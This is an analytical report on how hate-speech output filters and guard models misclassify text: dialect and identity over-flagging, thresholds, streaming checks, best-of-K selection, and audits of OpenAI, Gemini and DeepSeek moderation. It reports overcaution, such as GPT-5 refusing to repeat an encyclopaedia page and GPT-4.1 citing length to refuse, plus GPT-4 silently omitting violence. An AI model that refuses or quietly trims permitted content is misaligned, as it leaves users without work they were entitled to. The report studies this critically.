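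Shieldstral, trained specifically to accept different policies, flagged 34.2% of the random posts, while its general-purpose counterpart from Mistral flagged 9.7%. An editable policy is evidently not enough if the model's training makes it flag too much.

Even capable models can apply the same policy differently. Gemma 4 classified a crude sexual insult involving Christ as intolerance towards Christians, while Qwen 3.5 classified it as merely rude. One human reviewer accepted both decisions, and the other preferred Gemma's. Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether such differences disadvantage particular groups. Most of Bluesky's labels concern sexual content, violence or self-harm. The results are good evidence that newer models can apply a policy, but they do not show whether those models still over-flag dialect or reclaimed slurs.

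A policy that allows reclaimed slurs contains a rule and an exception, and models are known to have difficulty with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model had to name every rule that the chatbot had broken. The table gives the share of cases in which the model named all the broken rules and no others.

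| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Rewritten in invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The task is harder than an output filter's. A typical case involved about six broken rules, and missing one counted as a failure, whereas a filter usually needs only to decide whether to block a text. The sharp fall for gpt-oss-safeguard is still informative, because OpenAI offers it, among other models, for this purpose. Most of the loss from exceptions and conditions disappeared when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affected it. A developer could do the same, but would have to run the model many times for each response.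 Policies in invented terms remained hard for the model even with this method.

The strongest model, GPT-5.5, also relied on keywords. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of its mistakes on straightforward rules and attributed 54% to matching words without checking what the speaker meant. In one case, the policy prohibited the chatbot from suggesting that AI could qualify as a co-author for writing a large share of a paper. The chatbot said that "some might argue" for giving the AI credit, but that most guidelines do not allow it. GPT-5.5 wrongly judged that the chatbot had broken the rule. Guard models are prone to the same mistake with counter-speech.

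GPT-5.5 had similar trouble with exceptions. The most common error, 43% of those sampled on exception rules, was applying an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. If a hate-speech policy exempted reclaimed slurs, a model making this error could let an attack through because it contained a friendly word. Zhang and colleagues did not test slurs, so how often this would happen is unknown. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason helped considerably with complicated policies but made little difference with independent rules.

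Reasoning also takes time and computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computation in some of its launches. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI saves computation by using a small, fast classifier to select which texts a reasoning model reviews. If a developer used this arrangement for hate speech, the reasoning model could clear a reclaimed slur that the fast classifier had flagged, but it could not catch a coded attack that the classifier had passed, because it would review only the flagged texts.

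## How classifier errors change what a filtered model can say

When a classifier wrongly flags a response, a user loses an answer. Over thousands of responses, these errors also change the mix of text that readers see, because the classifier makes more errors on some kinds of text than on others. The size of the change depends on the error rates, how many times the developer checks each response, and whether the developer uses the scores to block text or to choose between several candidates.

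### The filtered distribution

A language model gives every possible text x a probability p(x). Suppose a classifier gives each text a score s(x), and the filter blocks texts that score at or above a threshold t. If A is the share of the model's output that scores below t, the filtered probabilities are:

q(x) = p(x) ÷ A, if s(x) is below t

q(x) = 0, otherwise

Dividing by A makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the resulting distribution the filtered model and notes that accepted texts keep their relative probabilities. If one accepted story was twice as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterwards.

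If an app asks the model to try again until a response passes the filter, the responses to each prompt follow the model's original distribution, conditional on passing. If the app shows an error message instead of retrying, the responses that readers do see follow the same distribution.

The effect on a group follows directly. If a service drops its blocked responses, a group's share of the harmless output becomes:

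share after = share before × (1 − group's false positive rate) ÷ (1 − overall false positive rate)

A group's share of the output falls whenever its false positive rate is above the overall rate. Retrying after a block reduces this effect, since a user who asked for a story in a dialect may still get one. But a retry that switches to standard English is more likely to pass the filter than one that stays in the dialect.

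### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model writes 10,000 texts, of which 100 are hateful.

| Kind of text | Outputs | Share flagged | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, general | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 8,820 |
| Harmless, minority dialect | 900 | 10% | 90 | 810 |
| Openly hateful | 60 | 90% | 54 | 6 |
| Coded hate | 40 | 30% | 12 | 28 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.4% | 336 | 9,664 |

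Only 66 of the 336 blocked texts are hateful, so four blocks in five are mistakes. This is mainly because harmless texts outnumber hateful ones 99 to 1. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing the same problem in intrusion detection, where even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are very rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 texts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the blocks would be correct.

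The dialect accounts for 9% of the harmless texts but a third of the false blocks. Its speech-suppression ratio, which is its false positive rate divided by the overall rate, is 3.7. A user who wants text in the dialect loses one harmless response in ten, but the dialect's share of the harmless output falls only from 9.1% to 8.4%, a change that someone reading a sample of the filtered output would hardly notice.

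The filter cuts hateful text from 1% of the output to about 0.35%, and more of what remains is hate expressed in coded language instead of slurs. Coded texts made up 40 of the 100 hateful texts before filtering and 28 of the 34 that pass. A developer who checked the filter by searching its output for slurs would therefore miss most of the remaining hate.

The invented rates combine to give a false positive rate of 2.7% and a false negative rate of 34%. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports similar rates, 3.5% and 35.6%, for Llama Guard 3 on one set of model responses covering many kinds of harm. On another set, the same model's rates were 35.3% and 3.7%, so neither pair is typical.

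### Choosing a threshold

The rates in the example are for a single threshold, assumed to be 0.5 in the next table. The rates for the other two thresholds are also invented.

| Threshold | General text flagged | Dialect text flagged | Open hate caught | Coded hate caught | Harmless texts blocked | Hateful texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 4% | 75% | 10% | 81 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 90% | 30% | 270 | 34 |
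| 0.2 | 8% | 30% | 95% | 60% | 990 | 19 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 15 more hateful texts but blocks 720 more harmless ones, or 48 for each additional hateful text caught. A developer of a homework app for children might accept that trade-off, but a developer of a fiction-writing tool probably would not.

Researchers often avoid this judgement by choosing the threshold with the highest F1, which gives the two kinds of error equal weight. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, did this for nine classifiers on text from language models. For Perspective and omni-moderation, F1 dropped on either side of a peak, so even a small change in the threshold affected the score. Perspective reached an F1 of 0.82 overall, but the team reports that it flagged 87 texts about gay people correctly and 508 wrongly. Those counts cannot be quite right,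 because they add up to 595 and the team generated only 486 texts per group. The team suspects that its choice of thresholds caused the wrong flags, since the study it was replicating did not show the same problem.

A single threshold also cannot normally give two groups both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, a condition that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. To meet it, the same share of each group's harmless texts must score above the threshold, and so must the same share of each group's hateful texts. In Ghimire's benchmark, scores for tweets in standard English bunch near zero, while scores for tweets in AAE spread much further up the scale. When score distributions differ like this, a threshold may equalise one error rate, but it would equalise both only by coincidence.

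Setting a separate threshold for each dialect can help. If a classifier added 0.2 to the score of every text in a dialect, hateful or harmless, then a threshold of 0.7 for that dialect and 0.5 for other text would equalise the true and false positive rates. These thresholds would not equalise both rates if the classifier were also worse at telling hateful from harmless text in the dialect. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) gives an example from outside moderation in which thresholds of 60% and about 70% produce the same true positive rate, 63%, in two groups. The false positive rates still differ, and no other pair of useful thresholds would make both rates match.

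Hardt and colleagues show that making some decisions at random can close the remaining gap, but by reducing the classifier's accuracy for the group it had been more accurate for. An output filter would also have to identify each text's dialect before choosing a threshold, and it would sometimes get the dialect wrong.

### Checking a long text in passages

Filters that work on streamed text check a response several times as the model writes it, and one flag is enough to stop it. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless passage with probability f, and the errors on different passages are independent, a harmless text of m passages is blocked with probability:

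1 − (1 − f)^m

If one flagged passage blocks a whole text and errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 2% per passage blocks about 33% of harmless 20-passage texts, and a rate of 10% blocks about 88%. If every harmless text in the worked example had 20 passages, the dialect's share of the harmless output would fall from 9.1% to 1.8%. A difference in error rates between groups that seems tolerable for single paragraphs can therefore lead the filter to block most long harmless stories in the dialect.

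Errors on passages of the same text are rarely independent. A story in a dialect uses that dialect throughout, so a classifier that misjudges the first passage is likely to misjudge the second. If one dialect story in ten has a narrator whose speech is flagged in every passage, and the other nine stories are never flagged, the error rate is 10% both per passage and per story. When errors cluster this way, the filter blocks fewer texts than the formula predicts. Whatever the dependence, the rate for whole texts is at least the average rate per passage and at most m times that rate.

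In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often repeated checking wrongly flags safe responses. They split responses into short chunks, about 16 per response on average, and had guard models judge the response so far after each chunk. Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe responses at least once, and WildGuard flagged 45%. The same models' F1 scores on complete responses imply false positive rates of at most about 14% and 7%, respectively.

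Repeated checking is probably not the only cause of the flags. Each check included all the earlier chunks, so the checks were far from independent, and the guard models had to judge unfinished sentences, which their developers had not trained them to do. Qwen3Guard's token-by-token version, which its developers did train on partial responses, flagged 13%. Many of the responses answered harmful requests, so ordinary conversations would probably trigger fewer flags.

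Developers have several ways to limit the build-up:

- **Requiring repeated flags.** Qwen3Guard's token-by-token version acts only when it judges two consecutive tokens unsafe. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, warn that requiring a long run of high scores would miss short harmful replies. Their filter stops a response at a single token scoring at least 0.975 or at two in a row scoring at least 0.70.
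- **Setting the threshold on whole responses.** De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, choose the threshold so that no more than, say, 5% of sound responses raise any alarm at all. They developed the method for models that get stuck repeating themselves, but it would work for hate speech too.

An overall limit can still allow a gap between groups. With the mix of texts in the worked example, a filter could meet a 5% limit while blocking 4% of harmless general texts and 15% of harmless dialect texts.

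### Keeping the lowest-scoring candidate

Instead of blocking text, an app can use best-of-K selection, where the model writes K candidates and the app shows the one with the lowest toxicity score. This avoids error messages because the app always shows something, even when every candidate would have failed a threshold. But it can remove a harmless dialect more thoroughly than blocking does.

Suppose half the candidates are in a dialect and the classifier always scores the dialect slightly higher, say 0.02 instead of 0.01. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would pass every candidate. Under best-of-K selection, a dialect text reaches the reader only if all K candidates are in the dialect. The probability of this is (1/2)^K, or about 6% for K = 4 and 0.1% for K = 10. If one candidate in eleven is in the dialect, as in the worked example, the probability for K = 4 is about one in 15,000.

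Selection has this effect because it uses only the order of the scores, so a tiny difference in score counts as much as a large one. If F is the share of the model's output that scores lower than a given text, and no two texts have the same score, selection multiplies that text's probability by K(1 − F)^(K−1). With K = 4, the lowest-scoring text becomes four times as likely. A text with a median score becomes half as likely, and one that scores higher than 90% of the output becomes 1/250 as likely.

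Real score distributions overlap, which weakens the effect. If dialect texts always score higher than standard ones, best-of-two selection reduces the dialect from 50% of the output to 25%. If they score higher only 70% of the time, it falls to 40%. The effect is also weaker when the user asks for the dialect. If 95% of the candidates are in the dialect, best-of-four selection returns a dialect text at least 81% of the time.

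Some evidence suggests that selecting among a model's responses need not make its output less varied overall. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), choosing the better of two responses slightly raised the ratio of distinct words to total words, from 0.100 to 0.103 in one setting. However, that test used only two candidates, and a measure of overall vocabulary could easily fail to show the loss of one dialect.

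The loss can grow if developers train new models on the selected text. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes simulations that repeatedly fitted a model to samples chosen by a biased selector. When each round's selected samples replaced the old data, the rarest component disappeared in the smaller samples.

### Why a small change in loss can hide a large omission

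To test whether a safety measure has damaged a language model, researchers often measure the model's loss on ordinary text. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens, and it is higher when the model predicts the text worse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) proved that filtering can remove almost all text on a topic while barely changing the loss.

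Their proof concerns a filter that occasionally accepts a flagged text, so that an app retrying a prompt cannot get stuck forever. Let c(x) be the chance that the filter accepts text x, and let Z be the share of all samples that it accepts. The filtered probability is then:

q(x) = p(x) × c(x) ÷ Z

If every text, however high its score, has at least a chance ε of acceptance, then c(x) is at least ε. Z is a share, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot make q(x) smaller. Therefore q(x) is at least ε × p(x). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives the bound:

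loss per token after filtering ≤ loss per token before + (−ln ε) ÷ n

Here ε is the chance that the filter accepts the least acceptable text. The overall share of text that the filter accepts can be above 90% even when ε is one in a million.

Suppose a topic makes up 10% of a model's output, and a badly biased classifier flags every text about it. If the filter accepts one flagged text in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), then −ln ε is 13.8. For a text of 500 tokens, the loss rises by at most 13.8 ÷ 500, or 0.028 per token. The model that Welbl and colleagues studied had a loss of 2.40, so the increase would be about 1%, and perplexity would rise by less than 3%. The topic's share of the output would fall from one text in ten to about one in nine million.

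The increase is small because the filter reduces the probability of a whole text once, and that reduction is averaged over all the text's tokens. In a text of 20 tokens, the same filter could raise the loss by 0.69 per token, which would double the perplexity. For best-of-four selection, Welbl and colleagues calculated increases of no more than 0.09 to 0.13 for text about various groups. They warn against taking such small gaps as a sign of low bias.

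The bound does not cover a filter that blocks every flagged text. With such a filter, ε is zero and the loss on a blocked text is infinite. But a developer who computes the loss from the language model alone will see no change, because an output filter does not alter the model's probabilities.

KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one whole distribution is from another, can be just as uninformative. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that for a filter that blocks every flagged text, the divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is −ln A, where A is the share of texts that pass. In the worked example, that is −ln 0.9664, or 0.034. It would still be 0.034 if all 336 blocked texts had been harmless and in the dialect, even though the dialect would then have lost more than a third of its output.

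## What output filters did to generated text in experiments and products

In 2021, two research teams tested output filters on text that language models had written, alongside other ways of making the models less toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model. Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained their own model with 1.4 billion parameters. Both models are tiny by today's standards and only continue the text they are given, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They are still unusually direct evidence of how filters affect generated text, because most audits of filters use text that people wrote.

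Both teams used best-of-K selection, which keeps the candidate the classifier scores lowest and so always returns some text. Xu and colleagues had GPT-2 write ten continuations of each prompt. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four, but stopped early if one scored below 0.01. The experiments therefore cannot show how often a filter that blocks high-scoring text would have returned nothing.

### How much toxicity the filters removed

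Welbl and colleagues compared their output filter with two other methods. In the first, they removed every training document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The second, PPLM, attaches a small toxicity classifier to the model's internal state and uses it to steer that state away from toxicity as the model generates text.

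Each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored them. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. The share of all continuations that scored above 0.5 would be much lower.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 63% | 28% |
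| Training data filtered at 0.1 | 56% | 20% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Output filter, with training data filtered at 0.05 | 8% | 1% |

The output filter did better here than the strictest data filtering, even though the comparison favored data filtering because the team used Perspective both to clean the training data and to score the results, while the output filter used a separate classifier. But the strictest data filtering did better on longer text. When the team allowed up to 100 tokens and cut off unfinished sentences, the figure for toxic prompts was 29% with the output filter and 24% with the strictest data filtering.

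The methods lowered human annotators' average toxicity ratings roughly in line with Perspective's scores. At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per method. Xu and colleagues' raters also found the filtered text less toxic than ordinary GPT-2 text, but the filter did poorly on toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely generated a non-toxic continuation that it could select.

### Effects on dialect and identity mentions

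Xu and colleagues compared their filter with three methods that change GPT-2's predictions: fine-tuning the model on non-toxic comments, PPLM, and GeDi, which combines GPT-2's next-token probabilities with those of a smaller model.

The study measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The test texts included tweets in African American English (AAE), versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and a separate set of tweets that mention identity groups. The study used Perspective to select harmless tweets, so the test probably leaves out many harmless AAE tweets that Perspective wrongly flags.

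| Tweets | GPT-2 | Fine-tuning | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, White-aligned | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| Harmless, White-aligned | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Harmless, AAE | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Harmless, identity mentions | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on text that mentions identity groups. The extra increase for African American English (AAE) was much smaller, with PPLM multiplying perplexity by 2.2 on AAE tweets. Fine-tuning multiplied it by 2.8 on AAE tweets and 2.5 on White-aligned tweets. Most of the gap between the dialects existed before detoxification, since GPT-2's perplexity was already three times as high on AAE tweets as on White-aligned ones.

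As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's steering strength, the ratio of the model's perplexity on AAE text to its perplexity on White-aligned text rose from 3.1 to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and finally 384.5. At the last setting, the model could hardly predict AAE text. The table uses a mild strength of 0.3 because GeDi's default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

None of these figures covers the output filter, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Xu and colleagues evaluated the filter only with human ratings. They took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, had each method add 30 tokens, and asked three crowdworkers to choose between the result and a continuation from unmodified GPT-2.

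The workers found the filtered text less fluent than GPT-2's. The filter and the other three methods all did worse on AAE prompts than on White-aligned ones in topic, fluency and style, and the drop was largest for topic. In one example, the prompt describes confronting a man who is disrespecting a woman. The filtered continuation of the White-aligned version stays on the topic of the confrontation, while that of the AAE version shifts to someone "in heaven".

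This is direct evidence that choosing the lowest-scoring output can serve speakers of AAE worse, but it comes from 50 prompts per dialect and one weak model. The paired prompts also differ in more than grammar. In that example, the AAE version has the in-group spelling of the n-word where the other has "guy", so the classifier may have reacted to the slur.

Welbl and colleagues found no loss of quality from their output filter. Raters gave filtered text an average score of 0.93 for consistency with the prompt, compared with 0.92 for unfiltered text. But the prompts came from web pages in general, so a problem specific to African American English could easily have gone unnoticed.

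Their main results on groups and dialects concern data filtering only. They compared each filtered model's loss, the measure on which perplexity is based, with the original model's loss on the same texts:

- **Gender.** The original model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Data filtering raised the loss more for female actors.
- **Ethnicity.** The original model did best on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), yet filtering raised the loss most for that group.
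- **Dialect.** The original model already did worse on AAE tweets (5.53) than on White-aligned ones (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Only about 0.07% of the documents in the original training data were in AAE.

The gender and ethnicity results show that data filtering can create a disadvantage where the original model had none. The dialect result matches what Xu and colleagues found for fine-tuning, and it comes from a larger model and different data.

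Welbl and colleagues calculated only upper limits on how much the output filter raised loss. With a threshold of 0.01, the limits ranged from 0.21 for text about Asian and European Americans to 0.30 for text about Hispanic Americans and female actors. The true increases could be the same for all these groups, and the paper's proof shows that loss can rise only slightly even when the filter removes almost all text about a topic. They calculated no limit for African American English (AAE).

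### High scores on harmless text

As a model's output becomes less toxic, a larger share of the text the classifier flags is flagged by mistake. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. The raters judged most of those produced under the strongest interventions to be non-toxic. The high-scoring texts included a description of a beer (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95).

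Many of the mistakes involved identity mentions. Among continuations scoring above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. This is plausibly because data filtering removed most of the openly abusive output, so identity mentions made up a larger share of what remained.

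The 30.2% figure is neither a false positive rate nor direct evidence about the output filter. In a rough check of 50 continuations, one researcher found that 32% were false positives, 34% were toxic and the rest were unclear.

Automatic scores were also misleading about dialect. When the team used tweets as prompts for the most strictly filtered model, 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of White-aligned prompts led to at least one high-scoring continuation. Human raters gave the continuations similar average toxicity scores, 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for White-aligned English. A developer who relied on Perspective might have filtered AAE output more heavily to close a gap that did not appear in the human ratings.

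Some disagreements about whether a filter made an error are disagreements about policy. Welbl and colleagues did not tell their raters about dialect or reclaimed slurs. They argue that a language model should not use reclaimed slurs because it belongs to no group, but they accept that this rule would be wrong for some applications. Helping a novelist write dialogue might be one.

The later product audits described below cover much newer models. They count refusals and flags, but do not repeat Xu and colleagues' test or measure whether a filter changes the dialect or quality of the text it lets through.

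### Television scripts and OpenAI's filter

The earliest reports of over-blocking in products describe single cases. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 labeled each output safe, sensitive or unsafe. According to *A survey on GPT-3* (2022), it labeled a positive text containing the word "lesbian" unsafe.

*Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's moderation service on a much larger scale. The researchers collected up to three synopses for each of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular television shows. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from these synopses, then sent the scripts to the moderation service along with 81 real scripts.

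| Source of script | Scripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |
| Real television scripts | 81 | 69.1% |

The service flagged half of the real scripts from episodes rated TV-PG, a rating that warns only about younger children. But real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while generated ones averaged 576 in a pilot test of the prompt. The longer scripts had many more passages that could trigger a flag, so the table does not show that the service is stricter with human writing.

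Most of the flags were for violence. Hate scores were very low for both real and generated scripts, even after the researchers adjusted for the different threshold in each category. The audit shows that an output filter can flag a good deal of mainstream fiction, but it provides little evidence about the hate category. The researchers also looked for differences between identity groups, but too few episodes had the relevant tags to support a conclusion.

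Users did not always lose a flagged script. In late 2023, ChatGPT wrote each response in full and then sometimes covered it with a warning or removed it. The moderation service returns the same flag in both cases, so the audit can't show how many scripts ChatGPT would have removed.

GPT-4 also moderated some of its own output. A few of its "scripts" were refusals, which a filter is unlikely to flag. The service flagged GPT-4's scripts less often than the scene-by-scene synopses they were based on, which suggests that GPT-4 left out some of the violence. Proebsting and colleagues cite the audit as a sign that newer models may moderate content as they write it. If so, a lot of content can be lost even when the flag rate is low.

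### Separate counts for the filter and the model

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested OpenAI's filter and its models separately. They asked the models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and also submitted the pages directly to the moderation service. A model that complied would output the page word for word, so the moderation result for the page approximates the result for the response. They repeated the test throughout the summer of 2025.

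| System | Flagged or refused | Most affected subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 2.4% | Topics that are politically sensitive in China |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | US political figures |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | Politics and government |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | Topics that are politically sensitive in China |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | Topics that are politically sensitive in China |

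The moderation service flagged different pages from those the models refused to repeat. Violence accounted for 81.5% of its flags, including one on a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. GPT-5 refused to repeat the page "Ethnic stereotype", citing derogatory stereotypes, although an encyclopaedia article describes such stereotypes without endorsing them. A more accurate output filter would not restore that page, because the model did not generate it.

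GPT-4.1's higher refusal rate may have little to do with sensitive subjects. In nearly 70% of its refusals, the stated reason was that the page was too long. Without those cases, its rate would be about 1.2%, the same as GPT-5's overall rate. Dai and colleagues kept them in the count because they doubted this explanation, since GPT-4.1 repeated many other long pages.

Repeating the test also let the team see which part of the system had changed. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while the rates for GPT-5 and the moderation service did not rise. Each topic had about ten pages, so the increase amounts to roughly four pages and could be partly chance. More generally, the moderation service stayed the same between announced updates, while the models' refusals changed without notice. A change in what ChatGPT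 will write therefore does not imply that OpenAI has adjusted its filter.

### Web chats, programming interfaces and languages

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual Standards* that the chat websites for Gemini and ChatGPT were more restrictive than the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. In October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements to the website and API of each product. Two of the researchers, working together, and two language models then judged which reply in each pair was more heavily moderated.

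| Judge | Gemini: website | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: website | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Each number is a count out of 100 pairs, and the remaining pairs showed no clear difference. All three judges' counts differ in the same direction, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the judge. The researchers' counts are so close that chance could explain the difference. A separate classifier that rated replies one at a time gave the opposite result for Gemini, marking 89% of API replies and 78% of website replies as moderated.

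The study is also weak evidence about output filters for hate speech. GPT-4o detected no excess moderation on Gemini's website for the hate-speech statements, and the researchers included no harmless statements for comparison. ChatGPT's website replies were about twice as long as its API replies, while Gemini's were about a quarter shorter. Lipphardt and colleagues interpret these differences as a sign that the website and API versions generate text differently, which a filter applied afterwards would not explain.

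The same group ran a far larger test in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues). They collected over 700,000 replies to 1,118 sensitive statements in 13 languages from 15 models, which they ran through APIs and on their own computers. They classed outright refusals as "hard moderation", and evasive answers, heavy disclaimers, ethical objections and false information as "soft moderation".

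By this measure, the models moderated 33.8% of replies in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on too little Zulu and defaulted to caution, but they did not test this.

For hate speech, the models refused outright in 8.5% of cases and moderated softly in 52.5%. Soft moderation was defined too broadly for the second figure to measure over-blocking. For example, when a user wrote that gay people are a burden on society and Gemini disagreed, the reply counted as soft moderation. Many developers would consider that a good answer, and a model can give it without a filter.

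One comparison in the study comes closer to isolating the effect of a provider's filter. The team ran DeepSeek V3 both through the company's API and on its own computers, where DeepSeek could not apply a filter. In the results section, the soft moderation rate was 26.8% through the API and 23.2% on the team's computers, but according to the abstract, the rate was higher on the team's computers. For statements about religion in China, the combined rate for both kinds of moderation was about 41% through the API and 24% on the team's computers. Either an extra filter at DeepSeek or different settings could explain these gaps.

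The researchers also noticed that moderated replies arrived faster than the others, after a median of 3.3 seconds instead of 6.0, and suggest that some filtering happens early. A simpler explanation is that the moderated replies were shorter, with a median of 398 characters compared with 906, and a model needs less time to write a shorter text.

### Telling a block from a refusal

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user usually can't tell which part of the product was responsible. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who tried writing with language models, one participant reported that the model wouldn't produce dark material because it seemed to treat the request as a sign of suicide risk. A self-harm filter could have caused this, but so could the model's training or the developer's instructions.

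The arithmetic shows why counting failures does not settle the matter. If a model refuses a share r of requests, and the filter blocks a share b of the answers it does write, then:

share of requests that fail = r + (1 − r) × b

Suppose 10% of requests for stories about Muslim families fail. The model may have refused all of those requests, the filter may have blocked all of the resulting stories, or each may have caused half of the failures. An outside auditor would see the same results in every case, but the developer would need to retrain the model in the first case and adjust the filter in the second.

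A response that disappears after the user has begun reading it suggests that a filter blocked it, and an apology that discusses the request suggests that the model refused, but neither clue is reliable. A developer on AWS can replace blocked text with a message that sounds like the model. In Dai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 sometimes returned an error code instead of a written refusal. The code might have come from a separate check, but the team counted both as refusals by the model. Models also sometimes leave out or summarise sensitive passages without declining the request, so the user may not notice any failure.

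Developers can often find out more than users can, by checking for the code that Microsoft's filter returns or by saving an OpenAI model's text and sending it to the moderation service separately. Dai and colleagues used the moderation service to estimate what ChatGPT would block, counting every page that the service flagged or the model refused. The estimate is right only if ChatGPT uses the same filter, with the same thresholds, as the public service. OpenAI could check this from its records of what the model wrote before the filter acted, but outside auditors do not have those records.

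## Whether training-time fixes avoid the same errors

Training-time fixes aim to make a model produce less hateful text, so that an output filter has less to catch. They still require deciding which text is hateful, and a wrong decision during training becomes part of the model and leaves no blocked text to inspect. If a chatbot refuses a harmless request and no filter has acted, the cause is usually how the developer trained the model.

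The decision comes from a different place in each method:

| Method | What decides which text is hateful |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A word list or a classifier |
| Preference training | A reward model fitted to people's choices between responses |
| Refusal training | Examples of requests that the model should decline |
| Training on a written policy | The policy, and a grader that applies it to responses |

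Developers usually combine several of these methods, so one model can have errors from more than one source.

### Removing documents before training

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts a language model's weights to better predict each next token in a huge collection of text. Documents the developer has filtered out don't affect the weights. If many of them are in one dialect, the model learns less of that dialect's grammar and vocabulary, and later reads and writes it less well. A developer can raise an output filter's threshold in minutes, but making up for missing documents takes more training.

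An early and well-documented case is C4, a collection of web pages used to train models such as T5. Its creators removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of search suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this step, inferring each document's dialect with a model that Blodgett and colleagues built from tweets. The word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English (AAE) and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

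Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the removed documents and classed 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. In a larger sample, only about 31% of the removed documents fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups covered medicine, law and politics.

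The word list was not the main reason that C4 contains so little AAE. After filtering, about 0.07% of its 365 million documents, or some 256,000, were in AAE. If the word list removed 42% of the AAE documents, there were about 440,000 before that step, which is still only 0.11% of the 395 million documents in the collection at that point. Other cleaning steps may have removed more, such as a rule that kept only pages a language detector classified as English with at least 99% confidence.

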